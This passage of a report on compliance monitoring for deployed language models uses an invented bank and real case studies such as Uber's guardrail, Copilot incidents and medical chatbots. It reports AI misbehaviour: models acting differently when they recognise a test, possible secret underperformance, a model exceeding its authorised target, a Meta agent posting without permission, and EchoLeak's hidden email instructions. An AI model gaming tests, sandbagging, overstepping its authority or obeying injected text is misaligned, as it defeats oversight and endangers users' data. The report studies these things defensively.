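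Providers can revise their safeguards soon after a launch. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 is dated 9 June. According to its change log entry for 11 June, the earlier text had described the initial version of one set of safeguards.

Other changes come from the deployer, its users or its regulators. A test of the model alone would not detect any of the changes below.

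| Change | Example at the bank | Check that could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| New questions | Cashiers ask which clients should buy the new savings product | Reading a random sample of real conversations |
| New documents | A department uploads a salary file that everyone can open | Nightly searches from a test account for each group |
| Altered permissions | An administrator gives a contractor the adviser role | Comparing roles with the personnel department's list |
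| New tools | The assistant gains the power to issue refunds | Paired tests with authorised and unauthorised users |
| New rules | Remarks about similar clients become violations | Regrading old conversations under the new rule |

Faults with identical symptoms can need different repairs. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, notes that an answer may be wrong because the provider updated the model without notice or because the document index contains an outdated regulation. Returning to an earlier model snapshot might fix the first fault but not the second.

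Test results can also depend on the deployer's own settings, such as whether the model reasons before answering. Kaplan trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice and varied the share of it that was subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the model's answers to test questions stayed as good as those of a model trained only on correct advice until the harmful share reached 90%. With reasoning off, its answers got steadily worse as the share rose. A deployer that tests a model with reasoning on, then switches it off to save time, may see behaviour that the test did not reveal. Kaplan deliberately trained the model on harmful advice, so the experiment does not show how often this happens in ordinary products.

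### Differences that break no rule

Some differences between two test runs are only random variation. Chen and colleagues asked two versions of GPT-3.5 the same opinion questions twice. Between the two runs, 2.8% of the March version's answers changed, as did 7.0% of the June version's. At these rates, if the bank reran a regression set of 500 questions, 14 to 35 answers would change without any update. Between the March and June versions, 27% of answers changed, far more than random variation would explain. The bank should run its own set several times on an unchanged assistant to measure how much the answers normally vary. It can then use a sequential test to decide when there is enough evidence that the assistant has changed.

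A real change in a model's answers may not break any rule. Chen and colleagues chose sensitive questions that a model should not answer directly, so GPT-4's drop from answering 21% of them directly to 5% was an improvement. A shorter summary of the Okafor portfolio differs from last month's but is just as lawful for an adviser to read. When the bank detects a change, it should rerun the regression set for every user group and have people read the answers whose verdict has changed from compliant to non-compliant.

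### Models that recognise tests

An evaluation can also mislead on the day it is run, because many models can tell when they are being tested. In November 2026, Anthropic reported on the internal states of Claude Mythos 5.2 during automated audits. In 43% of the transcripts, a judge concluded that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this influence a concrete choice. For three earlier models, the figure was between 32% and 36%. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic's system card gives little or no indication of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

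An informal experiment by peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, suggests that telling a model it is being tested can change its behavior substantially. On a task that tempted models to cheat, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark. The same line made little difference to Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The result is tentative because it comes from one task and a few days' work.

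Recognising a test does not always make a model behave better. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), from OpenAI, compares how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test had no significant effect. Telling it what the test was for had a large effect, and correct and incorrect descriptions shifted the results in opposite directions. A deployer therefore cannot assume that a model will behave worse in real use than its launch score suggests, or correct every score by the same amount.

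A model might also hide what it can do. According to Transformer, OpenAI wrote that if GPT-6 Astra deliberately underperformed in secret, "we would likely be unable to catch it". Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a broader warning in its change log that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

The bank's nightly searches from test accounts are tests too, and a model might detect that. This matters little for access to documents, because a deterministic check gives the same result either way. It matters more for the rule on investment recommendations, which depends on the model's behaviour. For that rule, the bank needs to grade real conversations, which contain fewer signs of a test.

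### What evaluation before launch does better

Evaluation before launch can prevent harm that monitoring would detect only after it occurred. According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), such evaluations help the company decide whether a model is ready to deploy and which safeguards to release with it. OpenAI strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions after tests showed that GPT-6 Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. These are the companies' own accounts, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the tests. But live monitoring probably could not have given the same warning before anyone was exposed to the risk.

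A second advantage of testing before launch is that the bank can control the comparison. It can give two models the same requests, documents and permissions, so any consistent difference comes from the models. After launch, a new product or a busy week may explain the difference just as well. OpenAI used this approach to test whether models facing difficult or impossible tasks would exceed their authority. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This is good evidence that the two models differ under those conditions, but it does not establish that Astra will always stay within its authority in real use.

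Testers can also create dangerous situations that are rare in real use. Suppose an attack occurs in one of every million conversations. At 40,000 conversations a day, the bank would face it about once every 25 days, and reviewers reading 3,000 random conversations a day would see it about once a year. Before launch, a test team could stage the attack 500 times in an afternoon, using invented clients, to measure how often it succeeds. The bank would still need live data to learn how often attacks happen.

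The bank should therefore keep its launch evaluation and record the model snapshot, prompts, guardrail settings, reasoning setting, documents, tools and user groups it covered. When one of these changes, the bank can use the record to see which tests it has to repeat, and the operations plan can require those tests to pass before release.

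## Accounts from organisations that run monitored systems

Some organisations have published accounts of how they monitor language models in daily use. These include details that experiments lack, such as how many people review flagged cases and what they do when they find a fault. But the organisations that publish are probably not typical. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* reports that in a national sample of US hospitals, only 58.1% monitored AI after introducing it in 2024, and hospitals that do no monitoring have no results to publish. Many accounts also come from the organisation's own staff, who choose which results to release.

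### Uber's lists of permitted requests

Uber has published one of the most detailed accounts. Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Guardrail*, describe a guardrail for the company's customer-facing agents. It starts from what each agent is for. A ride-booking assistant, for example, should not give medical advice, even if the question is harmless. Uber builds and applies the guardrail in five steps:

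1. A language model reads the agent's code and product specification and drafts an allowlist, which describes the kinds of request and answer that the agent should handle.
2. Uber drafts a blocklist from known attacks and, if the agent's owner wants, kinds of off-topic request.
3. Uber resolves any overlap between the lists, because conflicting rules make the guard's decisions less certain.
4. The guardrail runs in shadow mode, which means that it records decisions on live traffic without enforcing them. Uber adds legitimate requests that the allowlist had missed.
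5. Once Uber turns on enforcement, a guard model checks every request before the agent receives it and every answer before the user does.

To test this design, Pal and colleagues built PAGE, a benchmark of 2,180 messages for four agents that handle office work, Slack, banking and travel. They gave the same guard model five sets of instructions and tested each set on 2,000 of the messages.

| Guard's instructions | Accuracy | Incorrect approvals | False denials | Off-topic messages caught |
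|---|---|---|---|---|
| General description of the agent | 85.7% | 25.0% | 3.7% | 57.3% |
| Allowlist | 93.2% | 9.9% | 3.7% | 83.3% |
| Revised allowlist | 95.9% | 4.7% | 3.6% | 93.5% |
| Blocklist | 71.2% | 49.0% | 8.7% | 14.5% |
| Allowlist and blocklist | 94.9% | 2.0% | 8.2% | 96.8% |

Most of the improvement came from off-topic messages. The general description already caught 92.6% of attacks, but a blocklist cannot cover every use an agent isn't meant for. Adding a blocklist to the revised allowlist further reduced incorrect approvals but more than doubled false denials. Pal and colleagues prefer the allowlist alone, though a deployer protecting very sensitive data might choose otherwise.

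The comparison favours the allowlist, because Pal and colleagues used the same list to decide which messages the guard should block. The guard with only a general description had to guess what the list allowed. The results therefore show that a guard can follow a specific list well, but not that the list is right. To check whether the revision merely fitted the test messages, Pal and colleagues tested the revised list on messages they had not used to revise it. It scored 96.0%, compared with 92.4% for the original list on the other half of the benchmark.

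Uber writes one policy per agent, and the bank could likewise write one per user group. PAGE includes 288 messages that are valid for one agent but go to another, much as a request for a draft recommendation is right from an adviser but wrong from a cashier. These messages were among the hardest cases, and Pal and colleagues cite them to explain why the guard caught only 85.6% of off-topic messages to the Slack agent. The guard also blocked 92.2% of messages that combined a permitted request with a forbidden one, so an adviser who added an off-topic question to a portfolio request would probably get no answer to either.

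### Delay, versions and block rates at Uber

Uber wanted at least 90% of checks to finish within 100 milliseconds, which ruled out several models. The fastest candidate, Qwen2.5-3B, typically took 81 milliseconds but approved only 49–67% of legitimate requests. Uber chose Qwen3-30B-A3B, which approved 99–100% of them in about 95 milliseconds. Uber accepted more missed attacks in exchange for speed and fewer false denials. The chosen model approved 15% of a set of generic attacks, compared with 7% for a model that took 150 milliseconds.

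Pal and colleagues then measured the delay under load on a single processor. As traffic rose from 5 to 50 requests a second, the median delay rose from 19 to 25 milliseconds, and 90% of checks finished within 61 milliseconds. The slowest 1% took at least 77 milliseconds at the lowest load and 104 at the highest. These times are per check, and each exchange needs two checks. They exclude delays from the network and the surrounding application.

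To keep delays predictable, the software rejects any prompt longer than 4,096 tokens before the guard reads it. In a sample of live traffic, 2.1% of prompts were that long. The same share of the bank's conversations would be 840 a day, perhaps including some where an adviser pastes in a long client letter. The bank should log these rejections as checks without a usable decision, not as denials.

Uber logs each decision with the agent, the policy version, the delay and the outcome. When staff want to change a policy, they edit a copy and test it on clear cases, attacks and samples of live traffic, leaving out the examples that prompted the change. After a person approves the new version, it runs in shadow mode and then enforces decisions on a limited scale before it replaces the old one. If something goes wrong, Uber can restore the earlier version.

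Pal and colleagues warn that block rates don't measure errors. If a guard that usually blocks 2% of requests starts to block 4%, it may be stopping a wave of attacks or turning away twice as many customers. Similarly, when the active policy disagrees with one in shadow mode, either could be wrong. To measure errors, Uber uses a stronger model to label interactions without showing it the guard's decision. People then check the cases where the model and the guard disagree and a sample of those where they agree.

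Uber reports fewer than 1% false denials and fewer than 2% incorrect approvals in production. It doesn't say how many labelled interactions it used to calculate these figures, so their precision is hard to judge. The guardrail doesn't inspect the steps between a request and the final answer, so a bank that copied it would still need permission checks on document searches and tool calls.

### IBM's detectors and their human reviewers

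*OneShield* (DeLuca, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a guardrail that IBM has used internally since late 2023, typically for thousands of requests a day. Several small detectors run at the same time, each checking for one thing, such as personal data, health advice or text copied from a protected document. A separate policy manager uses all their findings to allow, mask or block the text. IBM can therefore apply different rules in Europe and California without changing the detectors.

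IBM also used the detectors on InstructLab, an open-source project in which volunteers submit examples for training language models. When a detector flagged a submission, the software kept it out of the project until someone on a triage team of about ten had checked it. The team confirmed potential violations in 8.25% of more than 1,200 submissions, or about 100. DeLuca and colleagues do not report how many flags the team rejected or how many violations the detectors missed.

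They report that 96% of the self-harm detector's flags were correct on its test set, where examples of self-harm were common. On the InstructLab data, only 30–38% were correct, even though the detector caught every known case and wrongly flagged no more than about 0.3% of harmless texts. Real cases were so rare that false alarms outnumbered them, as they would with the bank's judge.

### Payments, banking and housing guarantees

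At eBay, a language model writes summaries of the evidence in payment disputes. Agaram Sundar and Morabia (2026), in *Compliance-Scored Best-of-N Guardrail Orchestration*, explain how the company's guardrail chooses among several drafts. Each check *j* gives draft *y* a score *g*ⱼ(*y*) between 0 and 1, and eBay sets its weight *w*ⱼ. The overall score is

*C*(*y*) = Σ *w*ⱼ*g*ⱼ(*y*) / Σ *w*ⱼ.

The software stops when a draft reaches the required score or time runs out. Low-scoring and high-risk cases go to a person. A typical run makes five attempts within 20 seconds and reaches 91% compliance. Because the formula weights the rules, a document could score 91% while completely failing a rule with a low weight.

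People also reviewed the generated evidence. Agaram Sundar and Morabia estimate from 318 labelled reviews that 770 reviews gave an average rating of 3.17 out of 5. About three-quarters contained written comments, but only a tenth marked a problem from the standard list. A dashboard that counted only the listed problems would have missed most of the reviewers' feedback.

Unusually for such accounts, this one has a comparison group. eBay won 45.7% of the disputes that had AI summaries and 34.6% of those in the comparison group. Agaram Sundar and Morabia caution that cases were not randomly assigned and that the groups may have contained different kinds of dispute, and their figures suggest that this matters a great deal.

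| Type of dispute | Won with AI summaries | Won in comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 253 of 501 (50.5%) | 345 of 708 (48.7%) |
| Item not received | 46 of 152 (30.3%) | 191 of 840 (22.7%) |
| Overall | 301 of 659 (45.7%) | 536 of 1,548 (34.6%) |

Fraud disputes were easier to win, and they made up 76% of the AI group but only 46% of the comparison group. If the comparison group had had the same mix of disputes as the AI group, it would have won about 43%. The remaining gap is roughly three points, and other differences between the groups could account for some of it. The bank could make the same mistake by comparing violation rates before and after a new guardrail if advisers used the assistant more in one period.

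*Banking Done Right* (2025) describes the guardrail in Ryt AI, a retail banking assistant. A language model checks each message in the context of the conversation and returns a structured record of whether the message is safe, which rule it violates and what to tell the customer. A bank can use these records to count blocks by rule, but people still need to check how many of the blocks were correct.

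*From Forecasts to Auditable Reports* (2026) describes a housing-guarantee institution that gave 51 analysts and other practitioners a tool that writes risk reports. Ordinary software selects and validates the evidence, and the language model only puts it into words. Some fluent reports still contained unsupported claims, so the institution kept deterministic checks, a judge and review by analysts. When the developers tuned the underlying forecasts to catch more of the rare, serious cases, the analysts had more cases to review. A team that makes its checks more sensitive therefore has to consider how many extra cases its staff can review.

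### Monitoring abilities instead of tasks

A hospital may use one model to summarise patients' stays, write up consultations and prepare discharge instructions. If the hospital monitors each use separately, it may miss a fault that they share. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes capability-based monitoring, which groups uses by the ability they depend on, such as summarising, translating or extracting data.

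In their example, reviewers occasionally find missing information in all three kinds of document, but too rarely in any one kind to suggest a pattern. After combining the reports, the hospital finds that the omissions occur when the patient's record exceeds a certain length, so it can shorten the input for every use at once. The example is imaginary, and Kellogg and colleagues report no results from a hospital that works this way.

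The statistical argument is sound, however. Suppose the bank's reviewers normally find two omissions a week in each of three kinds of summary, and one week they find four in each. Random variation alone would produce four or more in a given kind about one week in seven, but 12 or more in total only about one week in 50, so the combined figure is a much better reason to investigate.

Combining results can also hide a problem, such as a high violation rate among contractors that barely changes the bank's overall rate. The bank should group results by ability when looking for faults in the model and by user group when looking for breaches of permissions. Kellogg and colleagues also expect very high-risk uses will still need their own monitoring.

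A case at Duke Health, a US hospital system, resembles their proposal. Duke's assistant, Scout, answers questions about one patient's record and cites the source of each claim. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that 2,635 users gave Scout 80,465 tasks in 11 months. In April 2026, clinicians testing a prompt for discharge summaries found that the model sometimes misread doses described in prose and added them up wrongly. The results looked plausible, so only reviewers who knew how clinicians write such notes could spot the error. Duke added a rule to the prompt under test telling the model to copy medication details word for word and never calculate doses. It later added the rule to Scout's standing instructions, which apply to all tasks.

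Duke's users can also save prompts for reuse, and the required evidence grows with the number of people who will use the prompt. Someone who is the only user of a saved prompt needs no further approval but must check every answer. For a group of up to about five, the prompt must be tested on at least five patient cases and succeed in more than 85% of them on accuracy, completeness and relevance. For 6 to 20 users, a team must evaluate at least 30 runs and send the results to a central office. Prompts approved for all relevant staff then undergo continuing automated checks.

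These thresholds are practical choices that nobody had independently validated. Five successes out of five is compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%. Only two of 752 saved prompts had completed approval for the whole health system, so the safety of most depended heavily on users checking the answers. Duke logs every use of a saved prompt, so it can find the people affected when someone discovers a fault.

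### Errors in live medical systems

Stanford Medicine reports error estimates from a similar assistant, ChatEHR. According to Shah Lab's *ChatEHR*, Stanford opened the chat version to about 7,000 physicians and other practitioners in September 2025 and had more than 3,400 active users by July 2026. Shah, Ambers and colleagues (2026) explain in *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* that Stanford monitors fixed tasks and open-ended chats differently.

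For a fixed task, such as checking whether a patient is eligible for a transfer, clinicians prepare a set of cases with correct answers. Stanford reruns the set whenever the provider updates or withdraws the model. It also periodically fetches some of the patients' data again and compares it with the original, because a change in the records system could cause errors even if the model stayed the same.

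Nobody can prepare correct answers for every question a clinician might type into a chat, so Stanford sorts the logged questions into types and examines the most common types more closely. It checked individual statements in summaries against the patients' records, using a 10% sample of sessions from roughly the first three months. On average, a summary contained 0.73 statements that the record did not support and 1.60 that contradicted it. These averages don't show how many summaries contained a dangerous error, because a wrong appointment date and a wrong drug dose would count equally.

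A German study came closer to measuring what automated checks miss. jAImes, a public chatbot run by a patient foundation, gives information about Parkinson's disease. *Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot for Parkinson's disease* (Lange, Mardi and colleagues, 2026) examined all 2,035 conversations from 129 days of use. An automated judge rated 88.6% of them as good and flagged 212 for review. Negative user feedback added 12 more. After a first review, two neurologists examined 45 conversations in detail and confirmed five critical failures. Three involved suicidal thoughts, and in one of those the chatbot offered no crisis contacts.

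The neurologists then read 100 randomly chosen conversations that the judge had rated good. Four contained critical errors, including an inappropriate drug recommendation. At that rate, about 72 of the 1,803 conversations rated good would contain such errors, with a 95% range of 29 to 177. The judge and users' complaints had led reviewers to only five. The judge's ratings had also been steady from month to month, so a dashboard would have shown little reason for concern.

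The account is unusually candid, partly because the neurologists who confirmed the failures had no ties to the foundation or the developer. But the judge ran only once, after the 129 days were over. Nobody was monitoring the conversation when the user in crisis received no help, and nobody could contact that person later because users were anonymous. The operator strengthened the crisis instructions immediately after the analysis, and the same conversation now triggers the intended response.

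The choice of measure can also change the conclusion. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* covers 1,469 patient records from 16 Kenyan clinics in 2024. The system's guidance agreed with local guidelines in 99% of cases, but physicians found actively harmful recommendations in 7.8% (115 cases), and 67 of these recommendations appeared in the final record. In 8.0% of cases, the system helped to fully remove a risk that was in the clinician's first notes. A compliance team that measured only agreement with guidelines would have missed both the harm and the benefit.

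### Teenagers and verified security professionals

AI laboratories set different limits for different groups of users. In September 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would estimate whether a user was under 18 and apply the stricter rules for teenagers when it was unsure. Parents can also link their account to a teenager's. If the software detects possible self-harm, a small team of trained people reviews the case and may alert the parents. In February 2026, OpenAI announced Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that lets security professionals who verify their identity use its models for defensive work with fewer restrictions. The answer to a technical question can help someone repair a system or attack it, so a single rule for all users would either obstruct defenders or help attackers.

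The bank can look up an employee's role, but ChatGPT has to infer a user's age, so it may place people in the wrong group before it applies any rule. Treating users of uncertain age as teenagers protects minors better but wrongly denies more requests from adults. Verification can establish who a security professional is, but not what they will do with the answer. OpenAI's announcements did not include error rates for either arrangement.

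### Who reviews, how often and what triggers action

Two other medical accounts describe regular reviews. In *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, clinicians rate answers from 1 to 10 and give reasons, and the project team discusses reported incidents every month. In *MATRI* (2026), reviewers of a maternal health assistant check live conversations every week for missed emergencies, unnecessary alarms and technical faults.

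| System | Who reviews | How often | What triggers action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's guardrail | Developers or security analysts | Periodically, and before every policy change | Confirmed errors, new attacks, new functions |
| IBM's InstructLab detectors | Triage team of about ten | Whenever a detector flags a submission | Any flag |
| Duke's Scout | Users, local teams, a central office | At each use, and before wider release of a saved prompt | A reported defect or a request for wider use |
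| Stanford's ChatEHR | Data science team, clinicians | Fixed tasks at every model change; chats by sample | Model updates, reported errors |
| jAImes | A first reviewer, then two neurologists | Once, after 129 days | A judge's flag or negative feedback |
| Health-record assistant | Project team | As reports arrive, and monthly | Clinicians' reports; critical issues first |
| Maternal health assistant | Reviewers of live conversations | Weekly | Recurring faults |

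Most of these triggers depend on a person or system detecting a problem. Uber and the jAImes team also check cases that seemed fine, which can reveal problems the usual checks miss. The maternal health team reads conversations to find recurring faults and says explicitly that it does not use the results to estimate an error rate. This is sensible because its reviewers filter the conversations first and do not treat their own risk labels as clinical judgements.

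The table cannot show which arrangement works best, because the systems differ in their users, risks and definitions of an error, and no organisation tested its schedule against another. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that Duke did not compile a complete series of incidents, so the faults they describe do not show how often Scout fails. They also report Scout's use by professional role, but not its errors, so nurses might be getting worse answers than physicians without anyone knowing. The bank can avoid this problem by recording the user group for every conversation its staff review.

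## Incident records and surveys

Organisations rarely choose to publish their worst failures. Customers, outside researchers, regulators and journalists reveal some of them, and the resulting records show how controls fail in real use. Surveys cover more organisations in less detail.

### Copilot and the "Confidential" label

Organisations can set a rule that stops Microsoft 365 Copilot from processing any email or document labelled "Confidential". In early 2026 this rule failed for emails in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. According to Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), customers first reported the problem on 21 January. Microsoft issued an advisory on 3 February, blaming a "code issue", and was rolling out a fix by 10 February.

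The fault therefore lasted at least 20 days, and probably longer. TechInformed, a technology news site, notes that public copies of Microsoft's incident record do not show when the defect began, how many organisations it affected or how many emails Copilot processed.

DIGIT reports that Microsoft said in its defence that nobody gained access to information they were not already authorised to see. This is plausible, because people may read their own drafts and sent messages. But the organisations had configured Copilot not to process these emails at all, and it processed them anyway. A bank that has rules for both who may see information and what a model may process has to test them separately, since a perfect result on access permissions would not have revealed this fault.

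The Office365ITPros author belonged to an affected organisation and learned of the problem only from a reader's comment. After the fix, he sent a labelled email about a fictitious "Project Bunny" and asked Copilot about the project. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the contents. The bank could run this test every night, with a labelled email in every folder. A test that used only the inbox would probably have passed throughout the incident, because the fault did not appear to affect the inbox.

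### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a security flaw in the same product. An outsider could send an employee an email containing hidden instructions, and Copilot might follow them, collect internal data and pass it to the outsider without the employee clicking on anything.

Goldman (2025) reports in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* that researchers at the start-up Aim Security found the flaw after studying how Copilot worked for about three months. They told Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft attempted a fix in April, discovered related problems in May and had finished the repair by the time Aim published its findings in June. Microsoft said the flaw had not affected any customers.

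Microsoft knew of a serious flaw for about five months before its customers did. There was a good reason for the delay, because early publication would have helped attackers. But it means a deployer cannot count on hearing about a provider's known flaws in time to restrict the product.

Reading a random sample of conversations would not have revealed EchoLeak either. The log would have contained no violation unless somebody had used the flaw, and even then Copilot could have hidden where the instructions came from. Only a deliberate attack by a tester was likely to expose the problem. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, recommend continuous testing of this kind, along with giving the assistant the least access it needs, filtering its inputs and outputs, and basing access decisions partly on where each piece of text came from. Clearing every participant before retrieval would probably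 have limited the damage too, if the check counted the sender of an outside email as a participant.

### An agent's advice at Meta

In March 2026 an AI agent at Meta contributed to an internal leak. According to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, an engineer asked a technical question on an internal forum, and a colleague used an agent to analyse it. The agent posted an answer without permission. An employee followed its advice, which let engineers without authorisation see large amounts of company and user data for about two hours.

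Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating. Knowles (2026), in *Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data in internal leak*, reports Meta's statement that the data did not leak outside the company. Meta also told the *Guardian* that "no user data was mishandled". That may mean that nobody misused the data, but unauthorised access by colleagues can itself be a breach under the GDPR's definition.

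The only permission the agent should not have had was to post without its user's approval. A person made the harmful change, so the agent did not need access to the exposed data, and a guardrail on its document searches would have detected nothing wrong. Requiring approval before the agent posted might have prevented the incident, as might having a second engineer review any change that opened data to more people.

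This case also shows a weakness in the bank's nightly searches from test accounts. A search that runs once every 24 hours has only about an 8% chance of falling within a two-hour exposure. The bank should also run the searches automatically after every change to permissions.

### Failures that reached customers

Singapore's first reported AI-related data breach involved the food retailer Bee Cheng Hiang. Chee (2026), in *Bee Cheng Hiang customers’ e-mail addresses exposed*, reports that a bad AI prompt led the company to expose more than 95,000 customers' email addresses. The company had sent marketing emails in batches of 1,000. Singapore's privacy regulator published the details on 21 September.

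*Singapore's First AI Data Breach Exposes 95,000 Emails* (Jungco, 2026) reports that the company had deployed AI-generated code without adequate testing. A trial mailing to a few of the company's own addresses would probably have revealed the mistake before any customer received a message. No assistant revealed the addresses in a conversation, so guardrails around a chatbot would not have helped. A bank that lets staff use its assistant to write software therefore needs to test that software as well as the assistant's answers.

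In the best-known failure of a customer chatbot, Air Canada's chatbot told a grieving passenger that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after travelling, although the airline had no such policy. A tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable. Bajaj points out that nothing in the system checked the chatbot's statements against the current policy before customers saw them. The Parkinson's chatbot that failed a user in crisis is a more recent failure.

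Monitoring can create a risk of its own because it requires a deployer to keep what people type. *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that a leak in October 2026 exposed private AI chats and business documents. Users could suffer such a breach even if the assistant obeyed every rule. The bank should regularly try to open its conversation log from an outside connection and from an ordinary employee's account.

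### Why incident databases cannot give rates

Several organisations collect cases like these in public databases. The number of cases they record depends on much more than how often assistants break rules. Suppose people hold *N* conversations and a share *r* of them violate a rule. If somebody notices a share *d* of the violations, and a share *p* of those become public, the expected number of records is

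*N* × *r* × *d* × *p*.

A database contains only the result of this multiplication, so if its records double in a year, assistants may have become less reliable, people may be using them twice as much, or journalists may have become more interested. The invented bank's violation rate of 0.2% would produce 29,200 violations a year, and quite possibly none of them would appear in any database.

Press coverage strongly affects *p*. Rao and colleagues report that a participant in a NIST workshop described incidents as "so dependent on news coverage". In the Meta case, for example, the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1471* was based on a single report, and its description lists most of the events as alleged.

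Summaries can also change what a case seems to prove. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs an AI incident monitor whose summaries are marked as AI-generated. Its *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026) describes a "rogue" agent whose actions led to the exposure, but omits the employee who acted on the agent's advice. Anyone counting breaches that agents caused on their own might include it by mistake. The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot AI Bug Exposes Confidential Emails by Bypassing Security Controls* (2026) concludes that the label failure led to privacy breaches, but Microsoft disputes this in its statement.

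Participants in the NIST workshops also said that organisations lack incentives to report voluntarily, and some did not know where to report bad model behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. According to research cited by Rao and colleagues, each database uses its own criteria and "AI incident" has no clear definition. EchoLeak might count as an incident in one database and only as a hazard in another, because no customer is known to have suffered harm.

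The definition of an AI failure can be very broad. Bajaj includes the UK Post Office's Horizon accounting system, which most people would call ordinary software. Horizon dates from 1999 and led to the wrongful prosecution of more than 700 people.

Bajaj also tried to measure how often failures go unnoticed. The collection has 50 incidents, of which 14 are synthetic and 36 are publicly verifiable. Of those 36, 53% were "silent", meaning that people discovered them only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review, typically weeks or months later. This percentage cannot be a rate for deployed systems in general, because the collection lacks failures that nobody discovered. One of Bajaj's six failure classes also counts as silent by definition, so the percentage depends partly on how many incidents belong to that class.

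Even a single record can be useful to a deployer. The label failure is enough to justify a nightly test, because it shows that a documented Copilot control can stop working without the customer changing anything.

### Access controls in breached organisations

Surveys can reach organisations that never appear in the news. The most detailed recent figures come from IBM's annual *Cost of a Data Breach* report. *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), IBM's summary of the latest edition, reports that about one in five of the organisations studied had suffered an attack on an AI model or application. Of those, 92% lacked proper AI access controls. Only 40% of all the organisations studied used access controls on AI models and data.

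Every organisation in the study had suffered a data breach of some kind, so these figures don't represent companies in general. According to Emerging Europe's *Policy without control*, the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, interviewed 3,558 people at 602 organisations about breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. IBM, which sells the kind of security products that the findings favour, sponsored, analysed and published the study.

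The researchers chose organisations by judgement instead of at random, and they believe their selection favours those with more mature security programmes. They did not test whether organisations that declined to take part differed. Margins of error are therefore meaningless for these figures.

By itself, the 92% shows only that most of the victims lacked access controls. A comparison with organisations that had no AI-related breach would give better evidence of whether the controls help. Emerging Europe gives the share with an AI-related incident as 21%, which is about 126 organisations. If 92% of these lacked controls, about 116 were without them and about ten had them. The published percentages then imply the following split.

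| | AI-related incident | No AI-related incident | Share with an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| With AI access controls (about 241) | 10 | 231 | 4% |
| Without them (about 361) | 116 | 245 | 32% |

Some of this large difference may come from how the questions were worded. The 40% refers to any use of access controls, while the 92% refers to "proper" access controls, and people whose AI system has just been breached may well decide that their controls were not proper. Organisations with access controls probably also take other precautions, so even a correct comparison would not show how many incidents the controls prevented.

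It is also unclear what the 21% includes. An IBM press release (2026) refers to breaches "targeting" AI models or applications, while Emerging Europe describes security incidents "involving" them. If a wrong access list let a contractor read the Okafor portfolio, only the second description would fit. The study is therefore better evidence about attacks than about everyday permission violations.

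The previous edition, IBM (2025), studied 600 organisations that had breaches between March 2024 and February 2025. It reported AI-related incidents at 13% of them, and 97% of that group lacked proper access controls. The share rose to 21% in the later edition, but each edition uses a different sample, so the rise does not show that the same companies became less secure.

### Policies and governance

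The same study covered whether organisations had policies to manage AI or detect its unapproved use. Security Management's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars* reports that the share without such policies rose from 63% to 68%. This figure combines organisations with no policy and those still writing one. The share in one group rose while the share in the other fell.

| Reported by breached organisations | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
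|---|---|---|
| AI policy in place | 37% | 32% |
| Policy in development | 22% | 33% |
| No policy | 41% | 35% |
| Strict approval process for AI deployments | 45% | 38% |
| Technology for AI governance | 39% | 33% |
| Staff training on AI risks | 36% | 30% |
| Regular audits for unapproved AI | 34% | 29% |
| Adversarial testing | 22% | 25% |

IBM's 2025 announcement gives the 34% in the audits row as a share of organisations that already had an AI policy. Only 37% had one, so this amounts to about 13% of the whole sample. Audits became rarer, as the table suggests, if the 2026 figure has the same restricted base, but more common if it covers every organisation.

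A deployer's monitoring covers only the systems it knows about, so it can miss AI tools that staff use without approval. For example, a bank could have excellent figures for its own assistant while advisers paste client portfolios into a personal chatbot account. In the 2026 edition, 43% of the organisations reported a security incident involving unapproved AI tools, up from 20%.

ITPro reports a survey by the security vendor SailPoint, which sells software for managing identities and permissions. In it, 39% of respondents said that agents had accessed unauthorised systems, and 33% said that agents had accessed inappropriate data. ITPro gives neither the sample size nor the exact question. The figures do not give a violation rate, because a company where this happened once would count the same as one where it happens every day.

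None of these surveys measures how teams evaluate agents in production. Adversarial testing, at 25%, comes closest, but a team might do that only before launch. The 58.1% figure for US hospitals is a more direct measure of monitoring, but it covers one sector and is weak evidence of its quality, because a hospital that reads ten answers a month and one that checks every answer could both answer yes.

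### What practitioners told NIST

NIST asked specialists what makes monitoring difficult. The result is NIST AI 800-4, by Rao and colleagues, which supplied the definition of compliance monitoring used here. It came out on 9 March 2026, according to NIST's summary, *New Report*.

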